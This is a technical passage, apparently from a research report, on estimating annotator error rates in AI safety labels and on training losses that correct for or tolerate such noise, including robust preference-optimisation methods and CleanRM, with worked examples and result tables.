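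With three annotators, the equations fit perfectly whether or not the annotators share a bias, so the fit can't reveal the problem. A fourth annotator adds a spare equation, which can reveal a poor fit. In this example, though, all four would have to label about 18,000 items for an 80% chance of detecting the poor fit. It would probably be more useful to choose annotators who are unlikely to share the bias, or to have experts check some of the unanimous labels.

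BeaverTails, with an average of 3.34 annotations per item, has roughly enough labels for this method. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation* suggests using an item's labels for other categories as the second and third opinions, which reduces the number of annotations needed. A policy with 14 harm categories provides many such labels, but the method requires them to be independent once the true label for the first category is fixed. This condition may fail because an annotator who skims a long transcript may miss the harm in several categories at once.

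### Anchor points

Clear-cut items, called anchor points, let us estimate the two error rates even when each item has only one label. If a prompt is certainly harmful (η = 1), its η̃ is exactly 1 − ρ_h, and if it is certainly benign, its η̃ is exactly ρ_b. In the opening example, where the guard's scores range from 0.18 to 0.93, the anchor-point estimates are ρ_b = 0.18 and ρ_h = 0.07. These are the largest error rates that could explain the scores.

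Patrini and colleagues train a model on the noisy labels as usual, then run it on a large set of items, which need not have labels. For each class, they find the item with the highest score, and the model's predictions for that item give one row of the transition matrix. They prove that this method recovers the true rates if the noise is class-conditional, each class contains some perfectly clear examples, and the model predicts the noisy labels accurately.

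One study reversed 5% of the labels on film reviews in one direction and 40% in the other. A network trained with a corrected loss reached 84.7% accuracy when given the true rates and 84.2% with estimated ones. For a simpler network, the figures were 80.9% and 73.0%. The study also used a dataset of a million clothing images with real labelling errors. To estimate the rates there, it compared the noisy labels with curated labels for 50,000 of the images instead of using anchor points.

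The highest score can be a fluke, so Patrini and colleagues usually take the 97th percentile instead. The percentile would fail badly when harm is rare. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the prompt at the 97th percentile is probably benign. Its score might be 0.30, which would put the estimated miss rate at 70%. The same problem may explain why the percentile worked poorly on an image dataset with 100 classes, each only 1% of the data. Patrini and colleagues found that the highest score worked better there, and suggest the small number of images per class as a possible reason.

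Even without this problem, the estimates can be wrong in either direction. They are too high if no item is perfectly clear. If ρ_b is 18%, the true ρ_h is 3%, and the most harmful prompt has an η of 0.95, the guard's highest score is 0.18 + 0.79 × 0.95, or about 0.93, and the method gives a miss rate of 7%.

Error rates estimated from the highest and lowest classifier scores are too low if annotators make fewer mistakes on clear cases than on others, which seems likely for safety labels. Suppose annotators miss 7% of blatant harmful requests and 45% of politely worded fraud requests, and that the polite ones make up a fifth of all harmful requests. The blatant requests get the highest scores, so the estimated miss rate is 7%, but the true overall rate is 14.6%. On the benign side, birthday greetings get the lowest scores, so the estimate leaves out the probably higher error rate on questions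 about killing a process. These are predictions from the formula, not experimental results on safety labels.

The guard's own errors also affect the estimates. If it memorises its training labels, its scores approach 0 and 1 and both estimated rates approach zero. Scoring items outside the training set reduces this problem, but accurate probabilities for individual items are still hard to learn when the data have many dimensions. According to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, the best achievable worst-case error shrinks only as n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of items, d the number of dimensions and α the smoothness of the probabilities. For a text representation with 768 dimensions and α = 1, a million times as much data would reduce that error by about 2%. Real text is probably far from the worst case, but anchor-point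 estimates depend entirely on these individual probabilities.

### Agreement between neighbours

When each item has only one label, the labels of similar items can stand in for extra annotators. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) uses this idea in a method called high-order consensus (HOC). HOC represents each item as a vector, finds its two nearest neighbours and counts how often each pattern of three labels occurs. It then searches for the error rates and the share p that best reproduce those counts, using the same equations as for three annotators.

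HOC assumes that an item and its two neighbours belong to the same true class, that their label errors are independent, and that the noise is class-conditional. If these conditions hold and items in each true class are more likely to receive the correct label than any other, the solution is unique. HOC doesn't require identifying clear-cut items, and because it uses the whole dataset, its error shrinks faster than that of a method relying on a few anchor points. Zhu and colleagues later used it in their audit of safety datasets.

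The first assumption held well for images when the vectors came from a network trained on clean labels. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, 99.99% of the groups of three contained images from only one class. The share fell to 88–89% when the network was trained on data with 20% of the labels wrong, and to 78–80% with 40% wrong.

Safety prompts may do worse, since a question about killing a process and one about killing a person share most of their words. If such questions are grouped together, even perfect labels will disagree within a group, and HOC will count those disagreements as errors. If every label were correct, half the items were harmful and a fifth of the groups contained both classes, the equations would give error rates of about 7% in each direction.

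Shared bias has the opposite effect. If annotators tend to flag any prompt containing "kill", and those prompts are each other's neighbours, the matching errors look like agreement about real harm. The larger of the two problems determines whether HOC's estimates for a safety dataset are too high or too low. The way the developer built the dataset also affects the estimates, as the split pairs in Anthropic's Harmless data showed.

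Zhu, Song and Liu also propose a version of HOC for content-dependent noise, which estimates separate rates within small regions of similar items. They divided CIFAR-10 into 300 such regions. For safety labels, local estimates might reveal a high false-alarm rate for prompts with violent words. But suppose a region contains only benign "kill" prompts, and annotators labelled 60% of them harmful. The label patterns are the same as for a region of harmful prompts with a miss rate of 40%. Because HOC assumes that the correct label is the more common one in each class, it would estimate a 40% miss rate and treat the harmless prompts as harmful.

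### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues developed confident learning, which counts disagreements between annotators and a model on items where the model is confident. The model must score items it did not see in training, so developers can train it several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time.

The confidence threshold for each class is the model's average score for that class among the items with that label. Suppose the items labelled harmful have an average harm score of 0.80, and those labelled benign have an average of 0.10. The method then counts an item as truly harmful if it scores at least 0.80 and as truly benign if it scores at most 0.10. For 10,000 items, 3,000 of them labelled harmful, the count matrix might be:

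| Annotators' label | Counted as truly benign | Counted as truly harmful | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5,700 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Harmful | 300 | 1,800 | 900 |

The next step is to scale each row up to its full size, so the 300 becomes 300 × 3,000/2,100, or about 429. Dividing each entry by its column total gives ρ_b = 429/7,191, or 6.0%, and ρ_h = 237/2,809, or 8.4%.

The scaling assumes that the 2,000 items left out have the same pattern of errors as the others with the same label. The model had low confidence on those items, so many of them are probably borderline, and annotators may have made more mistakes on them.

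The model's confidence can also be misplaced, because it learned from the same labels. If annotators flagged most of the benign "kill" prompts, the model may give all of them high harm scores. The method then counts the wrong "harmful" labels as correct and the correct "benign" labels as misses, so its estimate of ρ_b is too low and its estimate of ρ_h is too high.

Zhu, Wang and Liu's *Beyond Images* (2022) compared confident learning with HOC and with T-revision, a refinement of the anchor-point method. They added known label errors to text datasets and measured how far each estimated matrix was from the true one. With two classes, an error of 10 would mean the estimates of ρ_b and ρ_h were off by 10 percentage points on average. The datasets in the table have more classes, and for them the error is the average share of probability that the matrix assigns to the wrong labels. The last column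 shows their own version of HOC, which gives less weight to the parts of a text's representation that reveal little about its label.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | T-revision | Confident learning | HOC | Modified HOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, 18% | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| AG's News, 30% | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| AG's News, 54% | 14.0 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| DBpedia, 31% | 6.8 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
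| DBpedia, 47% | 14.9 | 14.4 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| DBpedia, 71% | 24.2 | 23.3 | 6.0 | 2.4 |

An error of 10 points is large compared with the differences that matter for safety labels, such as the 4.3 points between Zhu and colleagues' two estimates for BeaverTails. The test conditions were also favourable, since the added errors were class-conditional and the classes were topics, such as sport and business, that are easier to separate than harmful and harmless requests. However, the vectors came from BERT, a language model from 2018, and newer models may represent texts better.

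### Mixture proportions and selective classification

Another family of methods looks for groups of clear-cut items instead of single ones. The items labelled harmful are a mixture of truly harmful items and false alarms, and mixture proportion estimation estimates the proportion of each. Blanchard, Scott and colleagues applied it to asymmetric label noise.

Consider a dataset in which 20% of the "harmful" labels and 3% of the "benign" labels are wrong. Greetings make up 10% of the items labelled benign but only 2.06% of those labelled harmful, a ratio of 0.206. Blatant requests for weapons make up 8% of the items labelled harmful and 0.3% of those labelled benign, a ratio of 0.0375. If no other kind of content gives lower ratios, call these κ₁ and κ₀. Then the wrong shares are:

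a = κ₁(1 − κ₀)/(1 − κ₁κ₀) = 20%

b = κ₀(1 − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁κ₀) = 3%

Bayes' rule converts these into ρ_b and ρ_h, as in an audit. The method requires one kind of content that occurs only in truly benign items and another that occurs only in truly harmful ones.

The selective-classification paper, which Scott also co-wrote, reviews this work. The error of several estimators is guaranteed to shrink as 1/√n, apart from a small bias. The paper criticises some estimators for handling only two classes, which doesn't matter when the only labels are harmful and benign. Its more serious criticism is that Scott's original estimator requires an exhaustive search over possible groups of items.

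The 2026 estimator replaces this search with ordinary classifiers. The simpler of its two algorithms splits the noisy data in half and trains a score for "harmful" on the first half. In the second half, it accepts the items that score above a cut-off, chosen to give the largest share of "harmful" labels among them. It must accept a minimum number of items so that the result doesn't depend on a handful of labels. The share of accepted items labelled "benign" is the estimate of ρ_h, and the same procedure for "benign" gives ρ_b.

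For a selection rule chosen independently of the labels used for the estimate, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

[2/(1 − ρ_b − ρ_h)] · (R + ε) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/m).

Here m is the number of accepted items, R is the smallest possible share of accepted items that belong to the wrong true class, and ε measures how far the chosen rule falls short of the best one. If ρ_b + ρ_h is 0.25, R is 2%, ε is zero and m is 1,000, then with 95% probability the error is at most about 14 percentage points, of which 5 come from wrongly accepted items and 9 from chance.

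The algorithm that picks its cut-off from the data has a much weaker guarantee. With 50,000 items in the second half, its chance term exceeds 100 percentage points unless the algorithm accepts about 18,000 of them. The paper's other algorithm, which trains classifiers with different penalties for rejecting an item, has a more useful guarantee. If it tries 20 penalties and accepts 1,000 items, the chance term is about 12 points. Both algorithms did better in tests on image and letter recognition than these limits suggest. Their errors kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the anchor-point method levelled off.

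The estimator may work poorly when one class is rare, a limitation noted in the paper. In those tests, the algorithms had to accept at least 1% of the second half. If only 0.5% of prompts were harmful, at least half of the accepted prompts would be benign. With a ρ_b of 5% and a true miss rate ρ_h of 20%, the estimated miss rate would be at least 57.5%.

The paper recommends choosing the minimum by plotting the estimate against the number of accepted items. The curve typically fluctuates at first, levels off near the true value, then drops when items from the other class enter. Content-dependent noise could make this plot misleading. If annotators correctly label 93% of blatant requests but only 55% of polite fraud requests, the curve will drop as soon as the polite requests enter, even though they are harmful. A developer would stop before that point and report a miss rate of 7%. Averaging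 over a group gives a more stable estimate than using a single anchor point, but the group still consists of the items that annotators find easiest.

### Choosing a method

An audit is the safest way to estimate ρ_b and ρ_h in safety data, because the other methods rely on assumptions that are likely to fail when the data contain trigger words, polite phrasing and borderline requests. An audit can also test those assumptions, for instance by comparing the error rates for benign prompts with and without violent words.

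The cheaper methods are still useful for comparing datasets or deciding where to audit. Under class-conditional noise, the share of items labelled harmful must lie between ρ_b and 1 − ρ_h, and any estimate of the two rates should be checked against this constraint. HOC's estimates for Civil Comments violated it.

| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | How it fails for safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
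| Expert audit | Adjudicated random samples of both labels | Adjudicators apply the annotators' policy correctly | Rare harm makes ρ_h expensive to measure and magnifies adjudicators' false alarms |
| Repeated annotation (Dawid–Skene) | At least three labels per item | Annotators err independently once the true class is fixed | Shared reactions to words such as "kill" look like real harm |
| Anchor points | One label per item and a model with accurate probabilities | Some items are certain, and annotators err on them as often as on others | Clear cases hide errors on borderline and disguised requests |
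| Neighbour agreement (HOC) | One label per item and good text representations | Neighbours share a true class and have independent errors | "Kill a process" may be next to "kill a person", and neighbours may share a bias |
| Confident learning | One label per item and scores from a model that did not train on that item | The model is right when it is confident | The model learns the annotators' bias, and the count leaves out borderline items |
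| Mixture proportion estimation | One label per item | Each class has some content that never occurs in the other | Errors on the clearest content may be unusually rare |
| Selective classification | One label per item, with enough items in each class | A classifier can isolate a nearly pure group from each class | Rare harm contaminates the group, and easy cases dominate it |

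## Training losses that correct for label noise or tolerate it

A developer who has estimates of the error rates ρ_b and ρ_h can build them into the training loss, so that a guard trained on noisy labels is close to one trained on reference labels. Other losses don't need the rates and limit the influence of any single wrong label. These losses can keep a guard from memorising errors, but they don't generally correct the shift in its threshold that unequal error rates cause.

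### A loss that cancels the errors on average

Let ℓ_H be the loss on an item if its label is "harmful" and ℓ_B the loss if its label is "benign". For a guard that gives the item a harm score s, these are −ln s and −ln(1 − s). Natarajan and colleagues replace them with two new losses, L_H and L_B, chosen so that the annotators' errors cancel out on average. Annotators label a truly harmful item "harmful" with probability 1 − ρ_h and a truly benign item "harmful" with probability ρ_b, so the new losses must satisfy two equations:

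(1 − ρ_h)L_H + ρ_h L_B = ℓ_H

ρ_b L_H + (1 − ρ_b)L_B = ℓ_B

The solution is:

L_H = [(1 − ρ_b)ℓ_H − ρ_h ℓ_B] / (1 − ρ_b − ρ_h)

L_B = [(1 − ρ_h)ℓ_B − ρ_b ℓ_H] / (1 − ρ_b − ρ_h)

With ρ_b = 0.20 and ρ_h = 0.05, a "harmful" label costs 1.067ℓ_H − 0.067ℓ_B, and a "benign" label costs 1.267ℓ_B − 0.267ℓ_H. For a truly benign item, the average cost is

0.20(1.067ℓ_H − 0.067ℓ_B) + 0.80(1.267ℓ_B − 0.267ℓ_H) = ℓ_B,

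because the ℓ_H terms, +0.213 and −0.213, cancel. For a truly harmful item, the same calculation with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 gives ℓ_H.

The correction for false alarms slightly increases the weight of "harmful" labels and offsets the false alarms mostly through the "benign" labels. If annotators label 100 versions of the Python question, the 20 they label "harmful" add 21.3 units of ℓ_H to the total, and the 80 they label "benign" subtract the same amount.

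For the log loss, ordinary training pulls the guard's score towards 1 for a "harmful" label and towards 0 for a "benign" one. The corrected loss changes these targets to 1.067 and −0.267. Over the 100 versions of the Python question, the new targets average 0, which is the correct score.

### Four ways to use the rates

Patrini and colleagues call this method backward correction and compare it with forward correction, which keeps the labels and the log loss but applies the annotators' error rates to the guard's predictions. If the guard's score is s, the predicted probability that annotators will label the item harmful is 0.20 + 0.75s, and training compares that probability with the label they gave. The average forward loss doesn't equal the clean loss, but the same scores minimise both if the guard is flexible enough.

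A third method weights the labels. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, prove that with the right weights, any standard classification loss can be used despite class-conditional noise. *Analyze the Robustness of Classifiers under Label Noise* (2023) writes out the weights in terms of the two rates. In this report's notation, a "harmful" label gets the weight

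(η̃ − ρ_b) / [(1 − ρ_b − ρ_h)η̃],

which equals η/η̃. The developer first has to train a model to estimate η̃ for each item. If that model correctly gives the Python question an η̃ of 0.20, its "harmful" labels get a weight of zero and its "benign" labels a weight of 1.25. But if the model has memorised a wrong label and estimates 0.95, the error keeps a weight of 1.05.

The fourth option is to train as usual and move the threshold, here from 0.50 to 0.575. With unlimited data and a flexible model, all four methods flag the same items. But they treat individual labels very differently, as the table shows for a guard that currently gives the Python question a harm score of 2%.

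| Loss | Cost of a wrong "harmful" label | Cost of a correct "benign" label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss (also used when moving the threshold) | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Backward correction | 4.17 | −1.02 |
| Forward correction | 1.54 | 0.24 |
| Reweighting, with accurate weights | 0 | 0.03 |

Patrini and colleagues also compared both corrections with ordinary training in their film-review experiment, which used label error rates of 5% and 40%. Without these label errors, the two networks in the next table reached 86.7% and 87.8% accuracy. The last two rows of the table show results for losses that don't use the error rates.

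| Loss | Simpler network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 58.1% | 71.4% |
| Backward, true rates | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Forward, true rates | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Backward, estimated rates | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Forward, estimated rates | 73.0% | 84.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| Unhinged loss | 72.9% | 59.4% |

The corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the comparison did not include the simplest remedy, which is to move the classification threshold. With these error rates, an accurate model scores clear reviews of one kind near 0.60 and clear reviews of the other kind near 0.05. A threshold of 0.50 is so close to 0.60 that small errors in the scores will misclassify many reviews. Moving it to the midpoint, 0.325, might have recovered much of the accuracy without a new loss. When Patrini and colleagues reversed 5% and 10% of the labels instead, accuracy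 with the ordinary loss was within about a point of the best correction's.

The gains were also much smaller on real errors. On a million clothing images with naturally noisy labels, accuracy was 68.9% with the ordinary loss, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. The same kind of network reached 75.2% when trained only on 50,000 images with curated labels, and 80.4% when trained on the noisy images with forward correction and then on the curated ones. One likely reason for the small gains is that the real errors depended on the image, whereas the corrections assume that errors depend only on the true class.

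### Variance and wrong rates

Backward correction makes the training signal noisier. It widens the gap between the losses for the two labels from ℓ_H − ℓ_B to (ℓ_H − ℓ_B)/(1 − ρ_b − ρ_h). With noise rates of 0.20 and 0.05, this multiplies the variance due to label errors by 1.8. For the Python question, corrected losses of 4.17 and −1.02 have to average out to 0.02, which takes thousands of labels on similar questions.

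*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the backward-corrected loss can be negative even if the original loss never is. With the log loss, it has no lower limit. The target for an item labelled benign is −0.267, which no probability can reach, so the guard can always reduce its loss by pushing the score closer to zero. For an item labelled harmful, it can do so by pushing the score closer to one. A guard that can memorise individual labels can therefore keep lowering its backward-corrected loss without limit. The forward loss can't fall below zero, and its value for an item wrongly labelled "harmful" is never more than −ln 0.20, or 1.61.

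Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction usually worked better than backward correction. They suspect that inverting the transition matrix or changing the shape of the loss makes backward correction harder to train. When the inversion is unstable, they suggest mixing the matrix with one that assumes no errors, which reduces the variance but leaves some of the bias. An equal mix halves the assumed error rates to 0.10 and 0.025, which moves the guard's threshold from 0.40 to 0.45 instead of 0.50.

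Wrong estimates of the rates have a similar effect. If the developer uses ρ̂_b and ρ̂_h in place of the true rates, the guard flags an item when

η > 1/2 + [(ρ̂_b − ρ_b) − (ρ̂_h − ρ_h)] / [2(1 − ρ_b − ρ_h)].

Underestimating ρ_b therefore increases refusals. If the true ρ_b is 0.20 and the developer uses 0.10, the threshold is 0.43, and a provider that blocks flagged prompts still refuses the locked-phone question, whose η is 0.45. Underestimating ρ_h has the opposite effect. If the developer estimates ρ_b correctly but uses ρ̂_h = 0 instead of 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.53. Equal errors in the same direction cancel, so for a developer who is unsure of both rates, the difference between them is the most important thing to estimate accurately.

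Knowing the average noise rates accurately doesn't help with errors that depend on a prompt's content. Suppose annotators label 60% of benign prompts containing violent words as harmful, but the overall error rates for benign and harmful prompts are both 4%. Backward correction changes the guard's score for these benign prompts from 0.60 to (0.60 − 0.04)/0.92, or 0.61, which is slightly further from the correct label. Menon and colleagues show that the correction still works if each item's own rates replace the averages, but then the developer has to estimate those rates.

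### Losses that need no rates

Some losses tolerate symmetric noise without any correction. Let z be the guard's raw output, with its sign chosen so that z is positive when the guard agrees with the label. A loss is *symmetric* if

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is symmetric with K = 1. The log loss isn't, since the sum is 1.4 at z = 0 and 4.0 at z = 4.

The proof that a symmetric loss tolerates symmetric noise takes one line. Suppose z measures agreement with the reference label, and annotators reverse that label at rate ρ. The average loss is then

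(1 − ρ)ℓ(z) + ρℓ(−z) = (1 − ρ)ℓ(z) + ρ[K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(z) + ρK.

When ρ is below one half, this is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same guard minimises both. The proof doesn't require a flexible model, so it also covers weighted sums of features, for which Long and Servedio showed that convex losses such as the log loss can fail.

If the rates are unequal, the same calculation multiplies the clean loss by 1 − 2ρ_h on harmful items and by 1 − 2ρ_b on benign ones. With rates of 0.05 and 0.20, these factors are 0.90 and 0.60. A miss then counts 1.5 times as much as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.40, the same as in ordinary training. The weighting would make no difference if some guard could get every item right with the lowest possible loss, but no guard can do this when the data include borderline prompts. *Making Risk Minimization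 Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) constructs a new loss to handle class-conditional noise, which requires knowing both rates.

The alternative is to change what the guard minimises. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) recommends symmetric losses for two goals, the balanced error (the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate) and the AUC. For the balanced error, the developer adds the average loss on items labelled harmful to the average loss on items labelled benign. Let a and b again be the shares of wrong labels in these two groups, and let R_H and R_B be the average clean losses on truly harmful and truly benign items. With a symmetric loss, the total is

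(1 − a − b)(R_H + R_B) + (a + b)K.

Minimising it also minimises R_H + R_B, even when the error rates are unequal and unknown. According to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), Menon and colleagues first proved such a result in 2015 for a loss that counts mistakes, and van Rooyen and colleagues extended the part about balanced error to all symmetric losses.

However, balanced error is often the wrong goal for a guard. A guard minimises it by flagging every prompt whose η exceeds p, the share of truly harmful prompts. If half the training prompts are harmful, the threshold is the usual 0.50. If only 5% are harmful, the threshold falls to 0.05, which treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Training for AUC avoids this problem because the guard learns only to rank prompts. The developer can then choose a threshold using a small set of adjudicated labels.

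*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) proposes another way to learn without knowing the noise rates. For each training item, peer loss takes the usual loss and subtracts the loss on a mismatched example, which is a random item paired with the label of a different random item. This penalises a guard for matching labels that have nothing to do with the content. If the loss simply counts mistakes, the average peer loss is −2 times the covariance between the guard's verdicts and the labels. Class-conditional noise multiplies that covariance by 1 − ρ_b − ρ_h, so the same guard remains the best. But the guard with the highest covariance also flags every item with an η above p. Giving the mismatched examples a different weight would move the threshold to one half, but choosing that weight requires knowing ρ_h − ρ_b.

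Generalized cross-entropy takes a different approach, which is to limit how strongly any one label can influence training. If f is the probability that the guard gives to the annotator's label, the loss is

(1 − f^q)/q.

As q approaches zero, this becomes the log loss, and at q = 1 it becomes 1 − f, which is symmetric for two classes. For a guard that gives the Python question a harm score of 2%, a wrong "harmful" label pushes the raw output up with a force of 0.98 under the log loss, 0.063 with q = 0.7 and 0.020 with q = 1. A correct "benign" label pushes it down with a force of about 0.020 under all three. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the log loss therefore moves the score up, while the other two move it down.

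This protection also weakens the effect of some correct labels, because the loss can't distinguish a correct label on a difficult item from a wrong label on an easy one. If the guard gives a polite fraud request a score of 2%, a correct "harmful" label also produces a logit gradient of only 0.063 in magnitude when q = 0.7. The guard may therefore be slow to learn the disguised harms it most needs to learn.

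*Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trade-off on images in 100 classes, with 40% content-dependent label noise. When q was 0.7 or below, accuracy rose quickly and then fell as the network memorised label errors, while at higher values it rose steadily but stayed low. The paper's method raises q during training, usually to 1.5, because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise individual errors.

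Generalized cross-entropy doesn't correct the threshold either. With enough data, a guard trained with any q below 1 gives a harm score above 0.5 exactly when η̃ is above 0.5, so error rates of 0.20 and 0.05 still produce a threshold of 0.40. No loss that uses only the noisy labels can fix this in general, because the same noisy labels can be consistent with different error rates. For the guard whose scores range from 0.18 to 0.93, the correct score threshold is 0.555 if the error rates are 18% and 7%, and 0.50 if annotators make no errors.

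### Preference losses and errors that favour refusals

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the unbiased loss to preference pairs. They assume that annotators reverse every pair at the same known rate ε. If z is the preferred response's DPO reward minus the other's, and ℓ(z) = −ln σ(z), the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Their bound on how far the trained chatbot falls short of the best one grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks as 1/√n, where ε is the label error rate and n is the number of pairs. At ε = 0.40, the same guarantee therefore requires 25 times as many pairs as with no errors.

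ROPO and SymPO don't require ε. The ROPO loss, from Liang and colleagues, adds a sigmoid loss to the DPO loss to reduce the weight of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model. The full ROPO method also discards the pairs with the highest losses and generates new responses to make up for the lost information. SymPO, from Nishimori and colleagues, replaces the DPO loss with a symmetric one, such as the sigmoid.

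None of these three losses distinguishes a refusal from a compliant answer, so none can correct for annotators who favour refusals. The next table shows the result of fitting each one perfectly when annotators wrongly choose the refusal 20% of the time and the compliant answer 5% of the time. As before, the reference model refuses 10% of the time, β = 1, and p is the probability that the refusal is truly preferred. Robust DPO uses the average error rate, 12.5%. For ROPO, the table uses only the loss, with the recommended setting.

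| Training method | Refusals, benign (p = 0.02) | Refusals, borderline (p = 0.45) | Refusals, harmful (p = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.2% | 8% | 84% |
| DPO | 3.0% | 11% | 62% |
| Robust DPO | 1.5% | 12% | 100% |
| ROPO loss | 0.3% | 24% | 96% |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Unbiased loss with two rates | 0.2% | 8% | 84% |

Robust DPO subtracts too little from the refusals and too much from the compliant answers. On the harmful prompt, its corrected preference for refusing is 1.08. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the margin grows without limit.

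With enough training, the sigmoid loss makes the chatbot behave like a guard classifier, always giving the response that annotators chose more often. That suits clear-cut prompts, but annotators choose the refusal 54% of the time on the borderline prompt, so the chatbot always refuses it. With correct labels it would always comply. ROPO's loss lies between the two extremes. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses preserve only the order of the rewards, not their size.

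The last row uses Natarajan's loss with separate rates. If z is now the refusal's reward minus the compliant answer's, a pair in which annotators chose the refusal costs

[(1 − ρ_b)ℓ(z) − ρ_h ℓ(−z)] / (1 − ρ_b − ρ_h),

and a pair in which they chose the compliant answer costs

[(1 − ρ_h)ℓ(−z) − ρ_b ℓ(z)] / (1 − ρ_b − ρ_h).

To use this loss, a developer has to identify which response is the refusal and audit the two kinds of error separately. The loss also has high variance, like other backward corrections, and it assumes that annotators favour refusals to the same degree on every prompt.

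Experiments on language models provide little evidence about refusals. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, after reversing some of the labels at random. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won.

| Method | HH-RLHF, no added errors | HH-RLHF, 40% reversed | UltraFeedback, no added errors | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed |
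|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss already beat DPO by 3 points on UltraFeedback before Nishimori and colleagues added any errors, so only part of its 5-point lead at a 40% error rate reflects tolerance of the added noise. Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even though they gave it the true error rate. This conflicts with the results of Chowdhury and colleagues, who found it more robust than DPO on sentiment generation and on Anthropic's data. A sign error in the robust DPO formula in Nishimori and colleagues' appendix might explain the conflict, because it would turn the correction into label smoothing. Their proofs give the correct formula, so the error may only be a misprint. The comparison tested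 helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether the models refuse the right requests.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, hedge against wrong preferences instead of correcting them. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains on the worst case within a chosen distance of each response's share of the votes. The worst case always shifts that share against the model's preference, so training on it shrinks the margin further. With a distance setting of 0.1 and the same biased annotators, the preference for refusing rises from 0.215 to 0.345 on the benign prompt and falls from 0.935 to 0.857 on the harmful one. The chatbot then refuses 5.5% of the benign requests and 40% of the harmful ones, both worse than with ordinary DPO. If each pair has only one vote, DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

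### CleanRM: separate rates for each item

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the unbiased loss with error rates that vary from item to item. It trains reward models on single responses labelled positive or negative. If "positive" means safe, the two error rates for each item are ρ_b(x) and ρ_h(x). The two-stage method needs a small set of clean labels.

The first stage trains a small network that takes an item as input and outputs both of its error rates. The method uses these rates to convert the item's noisy label into a corrected value, such as the targets of 1.067 and −0.267 in the earlier example. It then compares the corrected values with the clean labels using optimal transport, which matches one collection of points to another with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between two items is small if their texts are similar and their labels agree. Training adjusts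 the network's rates to reduce the total mismatch. The second stage trains the reward model with Natarajan's loss and each item's estimated rates.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They kept 5% of each training set clean and reversed some of the remaining labels, with probabilities based on another reward model's scores. The noise was simulated, but it varied with content and had a separate rate in each direction. They measured performance with R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explains. R² is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the average.

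| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 | 0.383 | −0.187 |
| CleanRM with one symmetric rate for all items | 0.689 | 0.423 | 0.100 |
| CleanRM's item rates with forward correction | 0.735 | 0.444 | 0.232 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 0.483 | 0.343 |

CleanRM had the highest R² of the 21 methods in the main comparison on all three datasets, but five others had a lower mean absolute error on PKU-SafeRLHF.

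The second row uses the same rate for all items and in both directions, whereas full CleanRM lets the rate vary in both respects. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement from 0.689 to 0.803 came from allowing different rates in the two directions. Other methods that estimate a full transition matrix for the whole dataset scored between 0.684 and 0.733 on PKU-SafeRLHF. This suggests that letting the rates vary between items mattered more, although those methods also differ from CleanRM in other ways.

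Backward correction beat forward correction in the study by Pan and colleagues, who argue that forward correction biases the model when data are limited. Patrini and colleagues usually found that forward correction did better. The two studies used very different models and noise, so neither correction is clearly the better choice for safety labels.

CleanRM also needed few clean labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² stayed above 0.80 when Pan and colleagues set the error rate to 20% in both directions and used a fifth of the clean set, about 1% of the training data. But a small clean set may contain hardly any examples of a rare trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 asks about killing a computer process, a clean set of 5,000 prompts will probably include none or one. The proof that the method finds the right rates assumes that every group of similar texts contains both truly positive and negative items.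 A group of questions about stopping computer programs violates this assumption because all of them are benign.

To test the effect on chatbots, the team used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two language models with reinforcement learning. A judge model then labelled their responses to three sets of harmful prompts as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share labelled safe.

| Chatbot and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
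|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
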